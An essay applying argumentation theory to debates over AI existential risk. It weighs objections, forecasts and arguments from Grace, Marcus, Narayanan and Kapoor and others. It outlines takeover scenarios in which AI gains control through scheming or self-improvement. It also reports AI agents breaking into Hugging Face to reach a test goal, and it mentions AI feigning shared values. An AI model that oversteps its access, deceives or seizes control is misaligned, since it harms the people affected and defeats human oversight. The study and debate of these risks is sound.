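# What counts as adequate engagement with rival views in arguments about AI existential risk

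## What a risk argument claims and which rivals it faces

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk claim that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Such arguments predate today's systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made one at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title is also the usual term for AI that easily outperforms people at most intellectual work. In the autumn of 2026, these arguments reached a mass audience, as did the complaint that hardly anyone was examining them.

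Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. He wrote on X that both firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. A day after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

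Philip Ball, in Prospect, was dismayed at how little anyone had asked where the claims came from; reporters seemed to assume that people who make a technology must know best. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, likewise found that the media coverage offered few answers. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who called extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. But he and his RAND colleagues had also written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Some writers made the same complaint about the critics. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, objected that they were dismissing the people who warn as oddballs without addressing the warnings.

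Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, came close to this definition when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post that TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reproduces. Someone who shows that no AI system could kill every last person has answered Hubinger, who spoke of killing all humans, but has not answered a person who fears that humanity will survive without any say in what happens to it. The same distinction matters when reading forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of catastrophe), reports on a project in which AI systems act as the forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would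 include a billion deaths, so a consistent forecaster must rate it no more likely than that. But those figures don't limit the probability of a permanent loss of control, which need not involve mass death.

### The basic case

Katja Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, put the usual reasoning into a short outline. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, drew it from reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI, and by "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In paraphrase:

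1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, which means that it will act to bring about particular outcomes. Such systems are worth money, because the user can hand over an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. And a system whose preferences conflict with one another has some reason to tidy them up, which would make it pursue its goals more consistently over time.
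2. The outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Most goals give a system some reason to control everything it can, and a goal that resembles human values but leaves something out may still lead to a worthless future. Harmful goals can also be useful for a while: an AI that only maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the means to do so at everyone's expense. Even with a safe goal in hand, nobody knows a procedure for reliably giving it to a system that comes out of machine learning.
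3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it. They might do so fast, through superior technology and scheming or through a cycle of self-improvement. Or they might do it slowly, by gathering power and resources more easily than people can.

The conflict over resources does not require malice. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy them both, until there is only enough energy for one of the projects. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave much the same account to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He said that AI systems that want to run more computers and do not care about us would by default make the world uninhabitable for us.

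Grace wrote the outline to look for holes in it, and her list of counterarguments is a natural starting point for finding rival views. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Some of the evidence has changed since 2022, when she guessed that training methods at the time produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes than to an agent with a goal. In July 2026, as Big Technology recounts, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, to reach a goal in a test. This is fairly strong evidence that current training can produce goal-directed behaviour nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that such systems would seek control of the whole world or could get it.

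### Conditional claims and forecasts

Every step of the outline begins with an "if". Together the steps support a conditional claim: if people build superhuman AI, things will probably end very badly. They give no date, and they do not show that anyone will succeed in building it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has the same form. "By the end of the decade" is a forecast, and it needs a further premise about what people will build and when. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the relation is:

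P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(superhuman AI by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given superhuman AI by 2036)

A single figure such as Hubinger's does not show the two factors behind it. For illustration, two people might both report 10%. The first thinks superhuman AI has a one-in-eight chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance of proving fatal if it does. The second is certain it will arrive and thinks it 10% likely to prove fatal. A good case for slow progress contradicts the second person but hardly affects the first, who already thought arrival unlikely. The reverse is true of a good case that people can control such systems, so a critic who knows only the 10% figure cannot tell which case to make.

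Much of the autumn's debate conflated the two claims. Financial Express reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said there was "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030". If he is right, Coxon's date is wrong, but the conditional claim could still be true, since superhuman AI might arrive in 2045 and be just as lethal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus addressed the two claims separately. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the 2030 forecast, grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, and argues that even this would not lead to extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* notes the same pattern in an earlier comment, in which Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about timing but still found Coxon's account of the labs plausible.

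The forecast is generally more exposed than the conditional, because it needs almost everything the conditional needs and a date as well. But a conditional about all future dates has a rival of its own, the view that alignment research may succeed before anyone builds superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet" have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A reader who expects a working plan by 2060 can reject "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a general truth and still accept that building it by 2030 would kill us.

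People have checked a conditional claim of this kind before. In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared how fast the reaction would release energy with how fast the air would lose it, and found that the fire could not sustain itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this as a model for AI, and adds that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. The example illustrates the article's recommended attitude well, but the method is harder to apply to AI, because the physicists had a theory that settled the question and nobody has a comparable theory of what superhuman AI would want or be able to do.

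### Three kinds of rival

A rival view is any position that, if true, would weaken or replace the argument's conclusion. Many rivals are objections to a premise or to an inference. Marcus, for example, objects that he has never seen anyone carefully explain how motive plus superintelligence leads to the death of every human being. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, was more specific. He told Scripps News that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, that one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and that laws and supply controls also hinder anyone who has the blueprint. Soares replied that the worry concerns an AI that could start from almost nothing and devise means beyond human imagination. This answers the objection, but it relies entirely on the premise that intelligence overcomes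 physical obstacles of any size, which Xing doubts. The psychologist Steven Pinker targets a more basic assumption. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker thinks the whole case treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards.

Ball's point about insiders is also an objection, but to a different inference. Coxon's posts invite readers to infer that the danger is real because the builders believe in it. Doubts about the builders' motives or breadth of knowledge weaken that inference, but they don't affect Grace's outline, which doesn't depend on anyone's authority.

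An alternative forecast is a different account of how fast AI will develop and spread, and with what effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades, because applications and adoption lag far behind what the methods can do. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout. Narayanan repeated this view in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, and insisted that he is not an AI sceptic. A writer could answer every objection to every step of the basic case without refuting this forecast, because it competes with the argument as a whole. To deal with it, a writer has to compare the two accounts and decide how much weight each deserves. The blogger Scott Alexander does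 a little of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, and says that part of the remaining probability allows for Narayanan and Kapoor being right.

People can also accept the danger and draw a different conclusion about what to do. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon wants companies to agree on a slower pace or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he says his former colleagues understand the risk well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they had better develop the technology first. In public, though, Anthropic calls for a lawful way to pace the release of powerful models. If Coxon's account is right, the colleagues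 would agree that the risk is high, but their view is one of the most serious rivals to the further claim that companies must therefore stop, and more evidence of danger will not change their minds.

The sorting applies to claims, not authors. Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. Their timescale is an alternative forecast. They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, which is an objection to a concept the basic case depends on. And they recommend resilience over drastic intervention, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A reply that addresses only the timescale leaves the objection and the recommendation unanswered.

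### What engagement is for

Critics who ask for "engagement" may want different things. They may be asking whether the belief is justified. A person who knows of a strong objection and can't answer it may have lost the right to be confident, and philosophers of argument have theories about which objections have this effect. Critics may also be asking for fairness, since a writer owes opponents an accurate account of their views. Or they may care about persuading an audience, in which case a weak objection that everybody has heard can matter more than a deep but unknown one.

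Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. Coxon's thread spread more widely than almost anything else on the subject and helped get legislation proposed. But Marcus observes that Coxon has not, as far as he knows, made his argument explicit, so readers have to look elsewhere to judge whether the fear is justified. Grace's essay is very fair to the argument it criticises. She gives the reasons for each step before she attacks it, says that some of the gaps can probably be filled, and describes what the world might look like if a given gap mattered. But she says that she has not reviewed the literature, so the essay cannot settle how strong the case is, and a reader looking for a verdict may well leave unpersuaded either way.

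Fairness can also fail on its own. Singal's example is a *New York Times* column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, which, by Singal's account, attributes the insiders' apocalyptic talk to the way Rationalists (a movement that Yudkowsky founded) always think about AI. Newport may be right about the movement and right that catastrophe is unlikely, but his readers would still not learn what reasons the Rationalists give. Singal acknowledges that he knows some of these people. Marcus is fair to Coxon, defending him against false stories about his career and separating what he could know from what he was guessing. But in the same piece, Marcus is unfair to "Doomers" as a group when he doubts that they have any clue about how to bring about change in the real world.

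How much a writer must do depends partly on what the text is for. Xing accepted hand-waving in casual conversation, and perhaps in a debate, but thought that legislation requires a chain of physical and measurable evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government acting on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people who bear the consequences, and should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models. A forecaster might have excellent private grounds for thinking such models dangerous but no evidence to show the company that has to give them up.

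## Deciding which objections need an answer

No writer has room to answer Xing, Pinker, Marcus, Narayanan and every other critic of the basic case, so writers have to choose which objections to answer. Philosophers of argument have debated how to make that choice since the 1990s, mostly in response to a proposal by Ralph Johnson of the University of Windsor in Canada.

### Johnson's two tiers

Logic textbooks usually define an argument as a set of premises and the conclusion they support. Johnson calls this the "illative core" and thinks a complete argument also needs a dialectical tier, which answers objections and deals with alternative positions. People argue to persuade others by giving reasons, and they only need to do so when somebody disagrees or might. The audience will then usually know of some objections, and a sensible audience will withhold agreement until it hears how the arguer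 deals with them. Johnson (1997), in *Commentary on Govier*, compares an argument without a dialectical tier to a two-storey house that lacks its second storey. Johnson (1999), in *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, adds that arguers should be seen to be rational as well as being rational, and that someone who ignores a known objection seems evasive even if they could have answered it.

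In *Arguing Forever?*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1997) sets out Johnson's three questions for judging the dialectical tier, which ask how well an argument addresses alternative positions, objections, and consequences. For the basic case about AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast is an alternative position, and Xing's remarks about making viruses are an objection. The question about consequences is harder to apply, because a conclusion doesn't have effects in the way an action does. Govier suggested treating any bad consequence as another objection, and Johnson agreed. This works well for AI policy. If a pause by one company would only give the lead to a more reckless one, that is an objection to recommending the pause.

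In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Johnson made the dialectical tier part of his definition of an argument, and at one point wrote that an argument without a tier is not an argument at all. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he apologised for the confusion this had caused and settled on a weaker claim, that the paradigm case of an argument has a dialectical tier. His examples include John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression in *On Liberty* and Martin Luther King's *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*. McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a page of notes on *Manifest Rationality*, records the matching change to the definition. Under the weaker claim, a thread on X can be an argument even if it answers nobody. A book that sets out to prove that AI will probably kill everyone is much closer to Johnson's examples, so its author doesn't have the same excuse for answering nobody.

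### Why Govier accepts the idea and doubts the demand

Govier thinks the proposal is basically right. She and Johnson agree that the premises of a good argument must be acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion and jointly good grounds for it. An argument can meet all three conditions and still have a false conclusion, and somebody else can have an equally good argument for the opposite. For example, there could be a good argument that superhuman AI systems will have dangerous goals and another that people will keep those systems under control. A reader couldn't learn from either argument how to weigh it against the other. Requiring premises that are true and entail the conclusion would not remove the need for replies, because an audience may doubt true premises.

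She also has a practical reason, which comes from the psychologist Deanna Kuhn. Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about what causes failure at school, unemployment and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Between 30 and 40% could not describe a theory different from their own, and half could not state a single objection to their own view. One of them said, "I seem to have covered everything." People have little time to think in an interview, so Kuhn's figures are probably higher than they would be for writers with months to work. But they are a good reason not to rely on one's own imagination for objections.

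Her doubts are mostly about how much Johnson asks of arguers. Many questions have a huge number of possible alternatives, and critics usually raise objections after an argument appears, so the arguer can't have answered them in it. She imagines completing a case after years of replying to everybody, only for someone to read it the next day and think of a new objection. Johnson concedes nearly all of this. He agrees that nobody has to answer every objection, but replies that it doesn't follow that an arguer may answer none, and that arguers can often anticipate the kinds of objection they will meet.

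Govier's solution separates an Exhaustive Case from a Good Case. An Exhaustive Case needs a good main argument and fair replies to every objection and alternative anyone has put forward so far. A Good Case needs an argument and replies of the same quality, but it only has to answer the "dialectically significant" objections and alternatives. An objection is significant if it would defeat the argument were it correct, or if the audience takes it seriously, even if the arguer finds it silly. Govier admits that this is only a rough guide and leaves the arguer to judge how to weigh the two considerations.

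In both kinds of case, Govier counts a revision as a proper response. Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and then encounters a strong argument for slow progress, could keep the conditional claim and drop the date. A revision like this is often the best reply, and it takes less space than a rebuttal.

### The regress

Govier's other objection is more troubling, because it would apply even if critics raised only one objection. A reply to an objection is itself an argument. If arguments need replies to objections, so does the reply. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which in paraphrase are:

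1. Every argument must have a dialectical tier.
2. A dialectical tier consists of arguments, or at least contains some.
3. So every dialectical tier must have a dialectical tier of its own.
4. So every argument must have infinitely many of them.

The exchange between Xing and Soares shows how a reply can lead to further objections. Soares's reply relies on the claim that intelligence can overcome any physical obstacle, and if a critic objects to that claim, Soares needs another argument. If each argument drew two objections, the tenth round would require 1,024 new replies.

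A regress is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes theories whose regress reveals a separate defect from theories for which the regress itself is the problem. The regress itself seems to be the problem for Johnson's theory, because the theory is about what people ought to do, and nobody can have a duty to write infinitely many replies.

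Johnson answered Govier in three ways. First, he denied step 1, since he now claimed only that paradigm cases need a dialectical tier. Hans Hansen, another philosopher of argument, pointed out that the problem remains for arguments that do need one, and Johnson acknowledged the point without answering it. Second, he compared objections with premises. Critics can challenge any premise, and defending it requires further premises, which they can challenge in turn, yet hardly anyone concludes that good arguments are impossible. Whatever allows an arguer to stop defending premises should also allow them to stop answering objections. Third, he proposed to say more exactly which objections an arguer is obliged to answer, which takes us back to the problem of selection.

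The comparison with premises is the most convincing of these. Aikin develops it with three answers from the theory of knowledge, where the same regress threatens every justified belief. The first is that some reasons, such as direct experience, may need no supporting argument. The second is that a reply may rest on a system of beliefs that explain and support one another. The third is that every finite case may be incomplete. On this view, people stop because they are tired or because the audience agrees, and they should be willing to start again when someone has a further question.

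In arguments about AI, appealing to reasons that need no argument works where both sides accept the same evidence, but Soares's reply stops at the premise Xing doubts. Appealing to a coherent system doesn't settle much either, because Narayanan and Kapoor have one too. That leaves the last answer, which is less of a defeat than it sounds. *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) likewise argues that the regress need not worry even those who think speakers must defend any challenged assertion. At any given time, people have made only finitely many challenges. A writer can stop after a round or two, provided the reader can see what the last reply rests on.

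### Three ways to shorten the list

Johnson's first step is to count types of objection and ignore repetitions. If Noam Chomsky and W. V. Quine make the same objection, one reply will do for both. But this doesn't tell a writer which types to answer, and the result depends on how finely the writer sorts. Xing's point, for example, could go under "intelligence can't overcome physical obstacles", but a general reply to that would miss what he said about temperature, order of assembly and supply controls. A popular book can use broad headings if it answers the most specific version under each. In a journal article, the author should say whose version the reply covers, since reviewers will know several. In a policy brief, it makes more sense to group objections by the measure they count against.

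Johnson (1999) also held that arguers owe a reply only to serious objections, and only when the objector gives an argument. This seems too strict on objectors. Marcus, for instance, asks for a missing step between superintelligence and human extinction. The gap matters even if he can't prove that the step is impossible, whoever has the burden of proof overall. In a second paper with the same title, *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, Johnson (2001) is more lenient. He extends the duty to all responses, in proportion to their power to undermine the argument, and says a writer with too many to answer may not pick the easy ones. But he ranks alternative positions below objections, partly because they take more work to answer. That is a poor reason to put off answering Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which would replace the conclusion altogether.

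The philosopher David Hitchcock instead holds that arguers should deal with every objection they can reasonably suppose their audience will expect them to deal with. Johnson quotes this condition in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* (2007). Under it, a popular book has to answer readers who wonder why nobody would switch the machine off, but it may not have to answer Grace's more technical counterarguments, which few of those readers know. Authors can therefore leave more objections unanswered when their readers are less able to notice the gaps. Johnson had already complained in 1997 that audiences disagree among themselves and that good objections may be unknown to all of them.

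A journal article faces a much higher standard under the same condition, because its readers know the literature. The audience for a policy brief is harder to identify. Officials will expect it to address cost, legal powers and what other countries would do. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments must be able to justify a policy to those who bear its consequences, the audience also includes the companies and developers the policy would restrict. Govier has a good reason for keeping some test of this kind, because authors who decide for themselves which objections are sound may well favour their own side. Having to ask what other people take seriously checks that tendency.

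Aikin defines a defeater as information that is true, or that a person has good reason to accept, and that would leave the person's belief unjustified if added to their evidence. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. Aikin's example is learning that a witness has a motive to lie, and Ball's doubts about AI insiders undercut Coxon's testimony in much the same way. A rebutting defeater gives reason to think the belief is false. Evidence that people can reliably control superhuman systems would be an example. A reply can restore the original support, say by showing that the insiders do have the relevant expertise, or it can supply new support, for example by turning from Coxon's testimony to Grace's outline.

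On this account, an objection needs an answer as long as it is an undefeated defeater, meaning that it would defeat the argument and has not itself been defeated. Someone writing a popular book must therefore answer a fatal objection even if no reader has heard of it, whereas Hitchcock's condition would let the writer skip it. A journal article is the natural place to examine the premises, the inference, the clarity of the terms and the conclusion in turn. In a policy brief, the objections that matter are those that would defeat the recommendation. Doubts about a forecast of superhuman AI in 2030 may be harmless to a measure that would be worth taking even if the AI arrived in 2045, but evidence that companies could easily evade the measure might be fatal.

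Jonathan Adler thinks arguers may dismiss an objection they have good reason to reject without explaining why it fails. Aikin replies that this may be fine for the arguer's own belief, but a listener who doesn't know why the objection fails still has no right to be convinced. He applies this even to unjustified objections. That fits badly with his definition of a defeater, which excludes claims that are both false and unjustified. It is probably better to say that arguers need to answer such objections to persuade listeners, without claiming that justification requires it.

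All three limits assume a single author who does all the work. Wenzel (2002), in *Arguers' Obligations*, objects that rational decisions come from many people arguing, and that a letter to the editor with a good core argument and nothing else can be a contribution. This is a fair defence of a short opinion piece in a lively debate, but a weak one of a confidential brief to a minister who will hear from no one else.

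### A triage with invented numbers

Some rough arithmetic can help with the choice. Suppose that people build superhuman AI, and that an author then relies on three premises: the systems will pursue goals (probability 0.8), those goals will be bad (0.7, if the first premise is true), and the systems will be able to take control (0.5, if the first two are). All the numbers here are invented. The probability that all three premises are true is:

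0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

A critic objects that alignment training will mostly work. The author gives this an even chance of being right, and would cut the second premise to 0.2 if it were. The average for that premise is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and the result becomes:

0.8 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.18

Another critic objects that controls on laboratory supplies would hinder a takeover. The author gives this a 10% chance of being right, in which case the third premise would fall to 0.45. Weighting both possibilities gives the premise an average of 0.495 and lowers the result to about 0.277. The alignment objection removes more than a third of the original figure and the supply objection about 1%, so an author with room for one reply should answer the alignment objection.

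The 0.7 must be an estimate that leaves out the alignment objection. If it already allowed for a 50% chance that the premise's probability should be only 0.2, the probability would have to be 1.2 in the other case, which is impossible. An author whose estimate already accounts for an objection should not lower that estimate again for the same objection.

The arithmetic also makes the regress of objections and replies look less alarming. Suppose a reply halves the chance that the alignment objection is right, from 50% to 25%. The result then rises from 0.18 to 0.23. A further objection that only cancels the reply can lower the result by no more than that 0.05, and if it has an even chance of succeeding, the expected loss is 0.025. Later rounds will often matter less and less, but an objection to a reply can expose a worse problem than the original objection did.

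The method leaves out objections to the inference from the premises to the conclusion. Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the probability that they are all true, and the method treats the conclusion as certain if they are. But systems with bad goals might be able to take control and never do it, perhaps because several of them keep one another in check. If the conclusion were only 60% likely given the premises, 0.28 would fall to 0.168, a slightly bigger drop than the alignment objection caused. Also, 0.28 is not the probability of catastrophe, which could come about in ways the argument doesn't mention, so an objection can weaken the argument much more than it weakens the conclusion.

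Other objections are hard to include in the calculation because they don't belong to one premise. Pinker's doubt about treating intelligence as a single quantity could affect several premises. An alternative forecast competes with the whole argument, and an objection to a policy may leave every probability unchanged. Small objections can also add up: twenty independent ones that each removed 1% would together lower 0.28 to about 0.23. The author also supplies all the numbers. If the author had given the alignment objection a 5% chance instead of 50%, the result would have been 0.27, and the objection would have seemed barely worth discussing. It therefore helps to repeat the calculation with the figure a critic would give.

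### A rule for choosing

Govier later suggested a minimum, which Johnson (2007) quotes: find one alternative to the conclusion, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument, and respond to each as carefully as possible. Johnson found the numbers arbitrary and complained that the rule ignores how strong an objection is. Both criticisms are fair, but it is a reasonable minimum for a two-page brief. For anything longer, the following rule combines what is most useful in the proposals:

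1. List the known objections and alternatives, merge the duplicates, and keep the most specific version of each. Wenzel describes how debating students prepare a file of this kind and then use only the parts that suit the occasion.
2. Answer every objection that would break the inference, make a central concept unusable or push the conclusion below the strength claimed for it, however few people have heard of it. Use a critic's estimate of its chances as well as your own.
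3. Answer the leading alternative as a whole, even if it attacks no particular premise.
4. Answer briefly whatever else the audience will expect, including objections that seem weak.
5. Where a reply depends on something the critic rejects, say so and stop there.
6. Where there is no good reply, weaken the conclusion.

An author should then name the important objections left out, give the reason, and say what would change if they were right. Lack of space or expertise is an acceptable reason, but an objection that the author has tried and failed to answer belongs under the last step of the rule. In a book, this can go in an appendix, and in an article, in a paragraph on limitations. In a policy brief, two sentences may be enough: "We have not discussed the view that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. If it is right, our case for limiting the largest models fails, but our case for reporting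 security breaches does not."

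## Finding rival views and stating them fairly

Writers need to know what the objections are before choosing which to answer, and people are bad at working this out alone. Baron's (1992) review of Kuhn's book, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, reports that many of the 160 people she interviewed couldn't do it even for their own theories. Kuhn asked each person what someone who disagreed might say, what evidence that opponent might give, and what the opponent might name as the main cause. The most common failure was to offer an "alternative" that overlapped with the person's own theory, sometimes in the same words. Others denied that anyone would propose an alternative, or said they would reject one even though they couldn't think of any. Kuhn also showed people essentially useless evidence, such as a story about one individual that mentioned no causes, and they tended to read it as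 support for their own theory.

Kuhn's study included five teachers and five parole officers, and their familiarity with schools or crime did not seem to help them answer better. Five graduate students in philosophy answered every question successfully. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that describing a rival view is a separate skill from knowing the subject, so years of building AI systems may not help anyone state the case against their own view of AI.

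Attitudes to knowledge may partly explain this. According to Govier, 86 of the 160 believed, wholly or mainly, that experts can know the answer for certain, and these people usually assumed the experts agreed with them. Another 61 thought everybody's view is equally legitimate. Only 13 thought people can compare views and find some better supported than others. The two larger groups had little reason to look for objections.

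Baron admired the study but had doubts about its method. The interview pushed people to take a position and then asked how they knew it was true. Anyone who agreed with the alternative they had just described counted as only partly successful. He also thought people might produce more alternatives, or fewer, if they were simply asked to think aloud. *Natural born arguers*, a paper in Educational Psychologist, gives another reason for caution. It defends the theory that the main function of reasoning is to argue with other people, and reports that solitary reasoning is biased. If that is right, Kuhn's subjects might have done better against a real opponent, but a writer working alone doesn't have one either.

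### Where to look

Grace's list of counterarguments came mostly from her own head. In one note, she says one of her impressions probably came from reading Steven Pinker. In another, she cites what seems to be the standard book for a claim and adds that she hasn't read it.

This method is precise because someone who knows an argument well can see exactly where it might fail. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are "fragile" because an AI whose goals left out just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with endless repeats of one perfect moment. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns values from examples might likewise get everything slightly wrong instead of leaving something out, and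 Yudkowsky hadn't shown that slight errors are disastrous. Grace also mentions a possible answer, that training could produce a system that only pretends to share our values.

Her list is less useful for finding critics who start from different concerns. Most of it follows the steps of the basic case, so it has no obvious place for people who think talk of extinction is itself harmful. She does include one objection to the whole argument, that it proves too much. Corporations also pursue goals, their goals don't match humanity's, and they have more power than any individual, but we don't generally expect them to wipe us out.

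A literature review is a better way to find out what others have written. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases for English-language papers about existential risk and AI. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates, reading the abstracts and then reading more closely. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They concluded that the papers hardly ever discuss the material and political conditions that AI depends on, and that their authors show a striking disregard for counterarguments.

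Anyone can repeat such a search, unlike a list made from memory. But this one covered only peer-reviewed articles, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker evidence about the wider debate than about academic papers. Critics who want to know which risk scenarios to answer face a similar problem. Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of proposed paths to an AI catastrophe, and its organisers say that the field lacks a consolidated overview.

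The review of 81 papers has also been misattributed, which shows the danger of learning about a view second-hand. Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026) credits the review to Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, and quotes a sentence from Bareis and colleagues' abstract as his finding. Mueller's own paper is *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy. His institute described an earlier version in Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) as a critique of the assumptions behind fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. That version draws on computer science, economics and philosophy, and accuses the people who hold these fears of three fallacies, including treating machines as if they were human. The institute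 calls it the first systematic evaluation of those assumptions, though Grace's step-by-step list is two years older.

Intelligibberish also dropped a qualification Mueller had made. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of what technology will do to society, then explained why. The article omits that sentence, including the word "often", so his explanation seems to apply to computer scientists in general. Someone who relied on the article might wrongly criticize Mueller both for his choice of papers and for insulting a whole profession.

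Surveys can show how common a view is, which neither a list nor a review can do well. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the view is too common to ignore, but the result doesn't show why researchers hold it or when they expect AGI. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a better approach next year could answer "very unlikely" and still think AGI is imminent, so the result doesn't by itself justify the article's title. To learn researchers' reasons, surveyors would need to ask for them, preferably with open-ended questions.

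### Rewriting an argument as premises

Critics of the risk argument often argue in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely spell out every step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected such statements and rewrote them as three arguments with numbered premises. They did so because these criticisms were common in the media but had received little attention in academic journals.

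The Distraction Argument claims that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues based it on a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
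2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that discussion of existential risk is a distraction. They asked whether each of its supposed effects exists, whether the discussion causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a better explanation. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Among politicians, California's governor had signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported.

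Their numbered premises make it easy to see where evidence is missing, but also make the argument easier to refute than it needs to be. Premise 1 requires all four effects, but a critic could reasonably think that one is enough. The conclusion is that the discussion distracts, without specifying how much. Swoboda and colleagues admit that the effects could cause some distraction, and any amount would make the conclusion true. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether the uproar over Coxon's posts displaced anything.

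According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens our existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, poor foresight and malicious use. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so, the argument goes, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but they think we may have to study takeover scenarios to know which failings matter most. They also suspect that the claim about human failings is either false or trivial. If careless delegation to an AI and a lack of cooperation between researchers both count as human failings, then almost any harm from technology can be attributed to human failings.

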